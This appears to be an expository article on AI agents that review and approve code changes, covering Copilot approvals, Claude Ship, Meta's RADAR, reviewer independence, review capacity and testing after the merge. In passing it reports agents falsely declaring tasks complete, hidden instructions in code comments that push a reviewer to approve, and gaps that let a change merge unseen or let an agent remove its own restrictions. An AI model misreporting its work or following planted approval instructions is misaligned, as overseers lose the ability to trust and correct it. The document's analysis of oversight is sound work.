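The gate for payments and messages has to come before they are sent. An agent that wants to refund 90 customers could write the refunds and emails to an outgoing queue. A separate program with its own credentials would process them after somebody approves them. Until then, canceling a refund only requires deleting a row. The queue could also hold approved items for another hour to give the approver time to notice a misplaced decimal point before any money leaves the account.

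## Approval by AI reviewers

If every code change needs a person's approval and agents write most of the code, the approvers soon fall behind. In 2026, several software companies handed part of the reviewing to a *review agent*, an AI agent that examines a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. According to GitHub, more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent. A review agent can affect the accepted record in different ways, depending on which of four powers it has.

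### Comment, block, approve, admit

In the most limited form of AI review, the agent only comments on a change. Anthropic's Code Review, for example, posts its findings on the lines where it suspects a bug, and Anthropic says these findings neither approve nor block the change.

An agent with the power to block a merge can't make one happen. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses up to seven AI reviewers, each specializing in a subject such as security or performance, to check its engineers' merge requests. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are, and blocks the merge if it finds a serious problem.

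Cloudflare's agent also approves clean code. On some platforms, an agent's approval can count toward the approvals a repository requires. An agent can also have the power to admit a change without any human approval.

| Power | If the agent misses a fault | If the agent raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The usual reviewers may still catch it | Somebody reads a useless comment |
| Block | The usual reviewers may still catch it | The change waits until somebody clears the finding |
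| Supply one required approval | One person fewer has to look for it | A person reviews the change |
| Admit a change alone | The fault enters the accepted record | A person reviews the change |

An agent that can only comment or block does little harm when it misses a fault, as long as people keep reviewing as carefully as before, but they may become less careful. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's internal reviewer, Trębacz names developers' over-reliance on it as a new risk. If a repository requires only one approval and an agent can give it, a change can merge even if no one but its author has seen it.

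### Copilot approvals and Claude Ship

On September 1, 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's code reviewer supply a required approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count toward the merge requirements. Approvals that do count are off until an administrator turns them on. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so the online shop could let it approve edits to the help pages but not to the payments folder. If someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, and Copilot has to review the change again.

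Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship, a set of three agents. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how they divide the work. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward repairs failing tests, resolves merge conflicts and acts on reviewers' comments, but doesn't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies a policy that the team keeps in a repository file, and can approve changes where the policy allows.

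An approval policy sets rules for particular files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a team might require two people to approve changes to billing code, but only one to approve changes to test data once Code Review has passed. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is (a *classifier*). If several rules match, the strictest applies. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own merge.

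Anthropic's documentation also lists ways in which a change can merge although nobody but its author has looked at it:

- Nobody has made the Claude Approvals check a required one on GitHub.
- The policy requires one person, and the author counts as that person.
- The policy requires no people, and a bot wrote the change.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's approval fills the place.

Claude's approval doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has reviewed the code. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't automatically start a Code Review, so the approval may mean only that the change matched the rule. A team that wants both a review and an approval has to make the approval depend on a passing review. The author can also count as one of two required reviewers, which leaves only one independent reviewer. GitHub is stricter with code that Copilot writes, because approval from the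 person who requested the code doesn't count.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, calls the idea sound but objects that the permissive starter policy leaves agents' instruction files unguarded. If Claude can approve edits to those files, an agent could get a rule against touching refund records removed without human approval. Mawer proposes letting classifiers add human reviewers but never remove them. Under that rule, a wrong "low risk" answer can't reduce review below the normal level, but the classifier also can't save reviewers time on changes that really are low risk.

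Anthropic's *Claude Ship* advises teams to start in observe mode, in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce the policy once Claude's decisions match their reviewers'. The telecommunications company TELUS, a customer quoted there, uses all three agents but keeps a person in the loop.

### What Anthropic's own engineers still review

The team that builds Claude Code gives its agents more freedom than most customers are likely to. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) traces a change through the process. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the changed lines without the first agent's conversation in its context. On the pull request, several agents search for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.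 A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people.

The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview with two team members, Willison reports that code owners manually review all changes to the product's core, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. In the outer parts of the product, Claude increasingly does the whole review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) adds billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure automated tests to the areas that always need a person, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

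The team took more than six months to get this far. At first, people reviewed everything, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the agent seemed to catch every problem in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a test set for the agent. A new version of the agent must score better on that set before the team uses it.

The process has also failed in ways a human reviewer would probably have avoided. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another case, in which the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

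### How RADAR admits changes at Meta

Meta lets RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) accept some code changes with no person involved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the average change had more than doubled in size within a year, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

Many of RADAR's cases come from RACER, an agent that makes routine edits such as removing unused code. Each kind of edit has its own preset prompt, called a runbook. A change from RACER goes through these steps:

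1. RADAR checks the runbook's record for the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, and few of its changes may have ended in a revert or a human rejection. A daily cap, between 10 and 2,000, limits how many of its changes can enter the code.
2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code subject to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.
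3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 20% of changes go on to the next step. For runbooks with a strong safety record, the safest 50% do.
4. A language model reads the change and sorts each part of it into safe categories, such as formatting, or risk signals, such as a security weakness. One risk signal sends the change to a person, and so does a confidence score below 8 out of 10.
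5. RADAR waits before it merges the change, and a person can still reject it during that time.

Employees' own changes face a stricter default, under which only the safest 5% qualify. The author must also have enough experience and belong to a team that handles outages. If the change passes, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR applies tougher criteria to decide whether to waive the later review.

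When a script makes one exactly specified edit throughout the code, its changes skip the language model's review because people have already approved the script. IT departments similarly authorize standard changes in advance. Organizations within Meta can also set their own thresholds. One has loosened its risk threshold for bots so much that it filters out almost nothing, so the judgment is left to the language model.

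In May, the open-source machine learning project PyTorch announced plans for its own version of RADAR. The plan would limit automatic approvals to changes by maintainers who can already approve changes to those files, because the design relies on trust in the author (PyTorch, 2026). An outside contributor's change would still need a maintainer's review.

### How a risk score routes two edits

A risk score combines several facts about a change into one number, and thresholds on that number determine who has to review the change. How I AI describes a small company's bot, Merge Mommy, that scores pull requests from 0 to 100. Scores below 24 count as low risk, 25 to 64 as medium and 65 or more as high, and the bot approves only low-risk changes. A simple documentation edit scored 7.

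Suppose the online shop uses the same thresholds and adds up points for four things, with the invented values below. The first edit corrects the description of a gift box on a help page. The second changes three lines of code so that customers get refunds without returning the goods.

| What the score considers | Help-page edit | Refund edit |
|---|---|---|
| Files affected | 5 | 40 |
| Change in what the software does | 0 | 20 |
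| Difficulty of undoing the effects | 0 | 15 |
| Number of lines | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 76 |

The review agent finds no problem with the help-page edit and approves it, and the edit merges once the tests pass. The refund edit is shorter, but it goes to the Payment owner even if the agent finds no problem with the code.

The score can only reflect effects that somebody thought to include. If the shop's customer-service agent quotes the help pages as policy, a typo that changes a 14-day return period to 41 days would still score about 7, even though customers could hold the shop to the 41 days.

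Vercel, which hosts websites, introduced its classifier in stages. At first the classifier only recorded a risk level for each pull request, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the results were accurate enough. Vercel then showed engineers the risk level and the reasons for it, with a button for reporting mistakes. It let the agent approve low-risk changes only after that. In Vercel's largest repository, 58% of pull requests now merge without human review.

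### What the companies have measured

Published results measure different things, and few of them say how often a review agent approves a faulty change.

| System | Published result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot approvals | None in GitHub's announcement | How often Copilot approves a fault |
| RADAR | A third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes | The rates themselves, and how people would have done on the same changes |
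| The Claude Code team's process | The share of reverted changes fell by more than 40% from June to September | How much of this was due to the review agents |
| OpenAI's internal reviewer | 80% positive reactions | Faults on which the reviewer didn't comment |

Meta's RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. But it is supposed to pick safe changes, so a low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews them well. In an example that Adams and colleagues give, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 out of 10,000 changes cause an incident, 12 of those are among the 1,000 flagged changes and 8 are among the other 9,000. The incident rates are then 1.2% and 0.09%, so the score alone would produce a thirteenfold difference, even if the same people reviewed both groups. The published rates also cover all the changes that RADAR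 reviewed, including those that it didn't merge.

In RADAR's favor, experts who examined the incidents by hand didn't credit a human reviewer with detecting any of them, which seems to mean that ordinary review wouldn't have prevented them. Safety also held up after Meta raised a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. The paper's claim that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" is harder to use, because no duration can fall by more than 100%.

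At Anthropic, the share of changes that were reverted fell while the number of merges more than doubled. That share covers all changes, including those that people approved. Better models, better tests and more use of quick follow-up fixes in place of reverts could each have contributed to the drop.

OpenAI trained a dedicated AI reviewer, which it says automatically reviews every internal pull request. 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, which suggests that the comments are useful. The reactions don't measure missed faults, because nobody can react to a comment that the reviewer didn't make. An experiment at Datadog, which makes monitoring software, comes closer to measuring them. According to OpenAI, Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran OpenAI's Codex on each one to see whether its comments would have helped.

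Vaughan (2026), a blogger who covers Codex, summarizes a study by Zhong and colleagues of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects. The study found that faster review with AI was not necessarily better.

### Why two 90% reviewers may not catch 99%

Many of these systems run several reviewers on the same change. If two reviewers each catch 90% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults, so together they catch 99%. They catch less than that if they tend to miss the same faults.

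Let *s* be the share of faults that neither reviewer can see, for example because both run on a model that doesn't understand how a payment service handles timeouts. Each reviewer misses other faults by chance, at a rate *q*. Since each misses 10% overall,

$$s + (1-s)\,q = 0.1$$

and the share that both miss is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^2$$

| Faults neither can see, out of 1,000 | Faults both miss | Faults caught by at least one |
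|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 27 | 97.3% |
| 50 | 53 | 94.7% |
| 80 | 80 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0% |

With 80 shared blind spots, ten more copies of the same reviewer would still leave the total at 92%.

An AI reviewer catches fewer faults when it shares the author's blind spots. Suppose a model writes code with 1,000 faults, checks its own work and fixes 900. Of the remaining 100, 80 are faults the model can't detect. A second reviewer running on the same model will find about 20 of the 100, although it catches 90% of faults in general. A reviewer with the same overall catch rate but independent weaknesses would find about 90.

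Reviewers can share instructions and information as well as a model, so they can make the same mistakes. If the shop's instructions to both agents give the wrong return period, both will approve code that enforces it. If both read the author's summary of the change, a mistake in the summary can mislead both. The Claude Code team gives the second agent a fresh context, which deals with part of this problem, but that agent still runs on Claude.

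The best available figures on the effect of the choice of reviewing model come from paddo, a developer who has another company's model review changes after Claude has reviewed them. Both reviews covered the same change in 51 cases, and the second model found a serious bug in 29 of them, including a refund that the software counted twice after a timeout. About a quarter of all the second model's findings were wrong. The figures come from one developer's logs, which paddo calls "a signal, not a benchmark". One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews.

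Claude confirmed these bugs when it checked the second model's findings. This suggests that a model's blind spots affect its search for faults more than its judgment of faults already reported.

Vaughan (2026) summarizes a much larger study, of 248,641 pull requests, that is consistent with this but harder to interpret. AI reviewers commented less on code written by an agent from their own product than on code from other products. The reviewers may have overlooked faults, or the agent may already have fixed whatever they would have mentioned.

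Using a different company's model is probably the easiest way to restore some independence, though not all of it, because models from different companies share some weaknesses. In paddo's own tests, all the companies' models failed the same task. The shop could also give the reviewer different evidence by supplying the written refund policy instead of the author's summary, and by having it recalculate ten real orders instead of only reading the code. A person who knows something that isn't in the repository, such as what the shop has promised a supplier, adds a kind of independence that another model can't.

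The 99% figure assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the change. If a finding counts only when both reviewers report it, two independent reviewers that each catch 90% of faults will together catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it is the wrong rule for catching faults. It makes more sense to do what paddo does, which is to let either model raise an objection and then check whether it is true.

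A team can also measure how independent its reviewers are by replaying past faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 10 of 100 faults and their errors are independent, both should miss about one of the same faults. If they both miss the same eight, the second reviewer adds very little, because it catches only two of the 10 faults the first missed.

### Should a person decide every merge?

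Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review is no longer necessary for software quality. He says agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at lower cost than people. He considers it a dead end to have agents write the code while people must still review all of it. In his view, people approve the code without real scrutiny because it looks plausible and passes the tests, and the review queue grows as the agents improve.

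Others want a person to decide every merge. Grazier enforces this with a server permission, and SLSA's highest level normally requires two people to agree to each change. A person can be held accountable for the decision, doesn't share the model's blind spots, and won't approve a change because an attacker hid an instruction to do so in a code comment.

Monperrus is right that a person's approval can be a very weak check. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's prompts for permission to run commands. Users approved 97% of the prompts. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. People see these prompts all day and may review pull requests more carefully, but requiring them to approve every merge makes careless approval more likely.

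His evidence that agents can take over is weaker. The paper presents no new data and relies heavily on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix known software problems. Agents now fix more than 80% of them, but a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. The claim about cost also depends on the size of the change. Early this year, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the average price of a review at $15 to $25. That price is cheap for a large change, but an engineer who costs $100 an hour could review a three-line change for less.

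The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Meta and Anthropic keep it for much the same kinds of changes. The companies' results support letting agents approve routine changes where there are good tests and quick rollback. They don't show that agents could safely approve the other changes, because both companies still send their riskiest ones to people.

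On accountability, Monperrus replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in software planning and in monitoring after release, but this leaves open who is accountable for a bad merge. Accepting low-risk changes in advance settles that question, provided that the owner who is accountable for them also controls the policy file.

He concedes that nobody has fully solved hidden instructions. This is a good reason not to let an agent admit changes from strangers on its own. RADAR's exclusion of open-source code and PyTorch's restriction to maintainers both prevent this.

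A company can test its agent's approvals of routine changes itself instead of relying on either side's claims. Adams and colleagues didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, but the company can have people also review a random sample of the changes its agent has approved. If careful reviewers find no serious fault in 300 of them, the true share of approved changes with a serious fault that those reviewers would notice is probably below 1%. If they find several, the company's threshold is too loose, and it can use those examples to improve the agent.

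## Review capacity and testing after the merge

Even a gate that always asks the right person fails if that person has no time to look. Suppose the online shop's agents produce 60 proposals a day and its four reviewers can each judge ten. The backlog after *t* working days is

$$B(t) = (60 - 40)\,t = 20t$$

After ten days, 200 proposals are waiting. If the reviewers take them in order at 40 reviews a day, a proposal that arrives on day ten waits 200 / 40 = 5 days. By the time somebody opens it, up to 200 other changes may have merged, so the agent may have to rework it first.

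Cutting the flow to exactly 40 a day wouldn't be enough either. Reviewers need some spare capacity because proposals arrive unevenly and some take longer to judge. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (40 − *a*) days, where *a* is the number of arrivals per day. The average is a quarter of a day for 36 arrivals and a full day for 39, and at 40 it grows without limit.

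The shop has four ways to clear its backlog of 200 proposals. In the table, each one lets the shop decide ten more proposals a day than it receives, which clears the backlog in 20 days.

| Choice | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | Seven people judge 70 proposals a day | Three salaries, and months of learning the code |
| Limit proposals | Agents may open only 30 a day | Half of the agents' possible work doesn't happen |
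| Sort by risk | Review agents approve 30 low-risk changes a day, and people judge the rest | Faults in wrongly sorted changes enter the record |
| Read less | The same four people judge 70 a day | Time per proposal falls from 48 minutes to 27 |

(The last row assumes that reviewers do nothing else for eight hours a day, which is generous.)

Reading less is the only one of the four options that can happen without anyone deciding on it. Reviewers under pressure drift into it, and on a dashboard it looks the same as hiring three more people. A limit on proposals is unpopular but easy to introduce, and it makes the shop choose which work it wants most. Combining that limit with sorting by risk seems a better first step than relying on tired reviewers to read faster.

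### The slowest step sets the rate

Reviewing is only one of the steps that can hold up a change. For an organization where one person makes the final decision, Wang and Liu give this upper bound on the number of acceptable changes in a given period:

$$C_{\text{single}} \le \min\left(C_D,\; B_{\text{integration}},\; B_{\text{verification}},\; B_{\text{economic}}\right)$$

*C*<sub>D</sub> is the rate at which the organization can divide its work into separate changes. The other terms are the rates at which it can integrate changes, verify them and pay for them. Say the shop can divide its work into 90 changes a day, integrate 70, verify 40 and afford 120. It can then accept at most 40 a day, and doubling the number of agents doesn't raise that limit. Doubling review capacity, so that the shop can verify 80, raises the limit only to 70, because integration is then the slowest step.

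Wang and Liu call the bound schematic rather than calibrated, and nobody has measured these rates for a real organization. The rates also affect one another, and taking their minimum ignores this. If the shop verifies faster by reading less, for instance, more faulty changes reach integration and slow it down. The bound is still a useful reminder to find the slowest step before trying to speed up another.

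For organizations with several independent owners, Wang and Liu split verification into local and cross-area checks and add a limit for architecture. They don't think a long review queue justifies creating another owner with a right of refusal. An organization that lacks only reading capacity can add outside reviewers or review agents without changing who makes the final decision.

They also warn against measuring output by commits. The shop's agents might report 60 finished changes a day while the accepted record gains 40.

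### How much human review agents' code gets

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

A comparison with people's pull requests in the same projects suggests that those figures don't reflect neglect of agents' code in particular. The comparison covers a smaller set of projects, for which the researchers had both agents' and people's pull requests.

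| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of all the people's. Among pull requests with a recorded review, the shares were 42% and 47%. The low overall figure for agents' code therefore seems to depend heavily on which projects the sample includes. Within projects, the kind of participation differed. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% of their comments on people's pull requests.

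Recorded reviews can understate or overstate how much human review a change received. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues counted any comment as human review, even a "thanks", unless it was a command to an agent or an automated tool.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by people with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny for these pull requests than core members did, while the reverse was true for work done without AI. The non-owners may have taken on easier tasks, but they are also the least likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

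*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations with AI projects. Throughout the study period, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, however, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests without traces of AI and 36% for those with them, a decline that the share of reviewed changes does not show. Some of this decline may be harmless, since AI reviewers now make many of the comments that people used to make.

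### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

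The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and they attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's use of AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

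These percentages alone don't show how many more changes went unread, so the following table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but comments didn't keep pace with the volume, and nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave twice as many approvals without comment. The company was both sorting its changes and reading less. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

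The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. Developers also didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They list several things these measures miss, including undetected defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have used its "created by AI" label mostly on safer changes. Because the total number of pull requests grew, reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

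AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The result on rounds may not hold elsewhere, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

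### Supervising takes time too

Forty reviews a day may be too optimistic, because the people who review agents' work often also have to direct agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the work.

The researchers adapted Thomas Sheridan's model for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots into one with seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. A review can send the developer back to an earlier stage. For example, a payments engineer who finds that an agent misunderstood the refund rules has to correct the agent and then review the new version.

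Park and colleagues also applied the model to discussions on Reddit. Developers there reduced the burden by planning more carefully at the start, handing some supervision to other agents, and turning advice they kept repeating into standing instructions. The study describes the parts of supervision but doesn't measure how many hours each takes.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both can be true if agents remove a lot of easy typing and leave the hard thinking to developers. About 41% often saw agents declare a task complete when parts were missing or broken, so a reviewer can't safely start from the agent's own summary.

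### More changes, more incidents

Honeycomb, a company that makes software for monitoring other software, published figures on outages and other incidents along with its output. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. (The average day has roughly half as many.)

| Period | Incidents per quarter | Incidents relative to 2024 | Merge volume relative to baseline |
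|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 | About 2.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 | About 2.5 |

After the first quarter, incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than merges. That pattern reversed in the second quarter, and Honeycomb concludes that incidents rise roughly in line with the number of changes. Two quarters are too few to settle this. The company also hired engineers and reorganized during the period, so AI isn't the only possible cause.

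This fits with the share of reverted changes staying flat at He and colleagues' company. If one change in a hundred causes trouble, a company that merges 1,000 changes a month has 10 problems, and one that merges 2,500 has 25. The people who handle outages then have more problems to deal with, even though the rate is the same. Honeycomb reports strain on those teams.

Honeycomb says it has had no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits its defenses. It divides its systems into compartments so that a fault in one doesn't spread, releases merged changes in batches, and puts new features behind *feature flags*, which can turn a feature off without a new release. It now aims to keep each failure easy to contain, rather than to hold the number of incidents constant.

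### Anthropic's volume

Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like a peak rather than an average. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average.

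Anthropic says its bottleneck has moved from writing code to source control, builds and automated testing. In the terms of Wang and Liu's bound, the slowest step is now integration. A team of seven replaced Git with an in-house system, Scion, in a five-month migration. Automated testing alone needs around 25 million fresh copies of the code a day. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, the number of automated test jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and engineers patched the test-selection service three times before they found a lasting solution.

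Nobody can read 30,000 changes a day line by line. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, replaces line-by-line reading with several layers of agent review and keeps human review for regulated and critical code. Each stage of the work saves a document for use in the next, first the intent, then a specification, and then a plan. An engineer can therefore review a page describing what a change is meant to do and leave most of the code to agents and tests.

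For the shop's order-status change, the page might include the rule that a late payment reopens an expired order. The Payment owner can spot a bad rule there much faster than in 600 lines of code. But approving the intent doesn't show that the code carries it out, so that needs separate evidence.

### Testing between the merge and the release

Part of that evidence can come after the merge. At 30,000 merges a day, spread evenly, about 21 changes enter the main branch every minute. If a full test run takes 30 minutes, about 625 more changes will merge before it finishes. A company at this volume can run quick tests before the merge and slower ones between merge and deployment, the step that releases a new version to users.

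Full testing before the merge protects main, so everyone who starts from it can expect tested code. If full testing happens after the merge, it still protects customers, but main may contain undiscovered faults. Other agents will then build on those faults, much as the pricing agent built on the $12 kettle. To prevent this, the system can mark the latest revision that passed every test and have agents start from that one. In effect, the marked revision becomes the accepted record for developers, and later changes on main remain proposals until they pass.

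Finding a fault also takes more work, because a failed test run now covers many changes. The usual method is to test the revision halfway between the last good one and the failed one, and keep halving the range. With 625 changes to search, this takes up to ten further runs if a single change is responsible and the test is reliable. If two changes fail only in combination, like the shop's discount fix and gift-card page, the search will find whichever merged second.

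The tests have to be good enough to replace some of the reading. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds for a codebase where Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code. The shop could use all three on the discount fix:

- An end-to-end test goes through a whole purchase the way a customer would, and checks the amount charged.
- A property test generates thousands of orders and checks that a rule always holds, such as that no discount exceeds the price.
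- A differential test runs the old and new versions on yesterday's orders and lists every difference.

The differential test would expose the $500 gift-card discount at once. A person would still have to decide whether the smaller differences are corrections or mistakes.

At the new gate, the shop should record the exact revision it tested and released, the changes since the last release, the test results for those changes combined, and who decided to release it. Test results for the separate pull requests are not enough, because customers receive the combined changes. The shop should also keep each approved statement of intent with the changes meant to fulfill it.

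The last evidence comes from a *canary release*, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of its customers first and watches what happens. If the shop takes 600 discounted orders in half an hour, a 5% trial exposes 30 of them to a fault instead of all 600. However, the smaller trial also detects faults more slowly. If a fault affects one order in 200, there is an 86% chance that it affects none of the 30 orders. Detecting rare faults requires a longer trial or a test that looks for them specifically.

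### What rollback can repair

Rollback means putting the previous version back into service. It works well for problems such as a button in the wrong color or a page that loads slowly, and testing after the merge is least risky for changes that cause problems of this kind.

Like restoring a database, it doesn't undo charges or emails that have already gone out. It also doesn't help if the faulty version showed one customer's address to another, or if an attacker copied a password from it. For code that moves money, deletes data or controls access, the shop should therefore keep its full checks before the merge, or at least before any customer sees the change.

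Data written by new code can also make a rollback unsafe. Suppose the new order-status code runs for a day and marks 300 orders "expired". The old code handles only "active" and "cancelled", so it may fail on those orders after a rollback. Teams usually prevent this by first releasing code that can read the new status, and only later letting the software write it. The shop can then roll back to a version that can still read its data.

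Large batches also make rollback more disruptive. Rolling back a release of 50 changes to remove one faulty change also removes the other 49, and customers may already depend on some of them. If the faulty change is behind a feature flag, the team can turn off that change alone. Otherwise, an engineer or agent has to repair the new version, which is harder when nobody knows the code well. InfoQ reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

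### Measuring whether people review

Organizations that change how they review need to know whether the remaining review works. Most of the numbers that platforms supply automatically don't help much with this.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | How often reviewers satisfied the gate | It rises when people stop reading |
| Time from request to approval | How long authors wait | A five-day wait can end in a ten-second glance |
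| Active reading time | Whether anyone had the change open and moved through it | A person can scroll without thinking |
| Later reversals and incidents | Some of the faults that review let through | They come late and miss faults nobody noticed |
| Planted faults found | How often reviewers catch faults of a known kind | Real faults may be harder to see |

Elapsed time is especially easy to misread. Reviews of AI-written code took 20% longer at He and colleagues' company, which could reflect more careful reading or more time in a queue. The additional comments suggest that reviewers were engaging with the code, but a record of active reading time would be stronger evidence.

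Reverts are a useful measure if the company compares changes of similar risk and also counts quick repairs, since a team can fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. They work less well as the only target. According to Wang, the Claude Code team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. A team that does this could cut review too much and not find out for months if the damage is code that slowly becomes harder to change.

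Planting faults is the most direct way to measure how many faults reviewers catch. The shop adds a known fault to a copy of an ordinary change, sends the copy to review, and blocks it from merging whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers find 12 of 20 faults, their catch rate is around 60%, although with so few trials the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The faults should resemble those that have hurt the shop before. Some should be faults that only someone who knows the refund policy would recognize, since the Bashi AI engineers found such outside checks the most useful.

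Reviewers should know that the shop plants faults, but not where. Managers should use the results to set workloads, not to rank people, because reviewers who are ranked will spend their time hunting for the planted faults. Wang and Liu similarly prefer aggregated data and voluntary reports for measuring attention, because surveillance can change the behavior it is supposed to measure. The shop could run the exercise for one month at ten reviews per person per day and for another month at fifteen. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the queue got shorter because reviewers read less.
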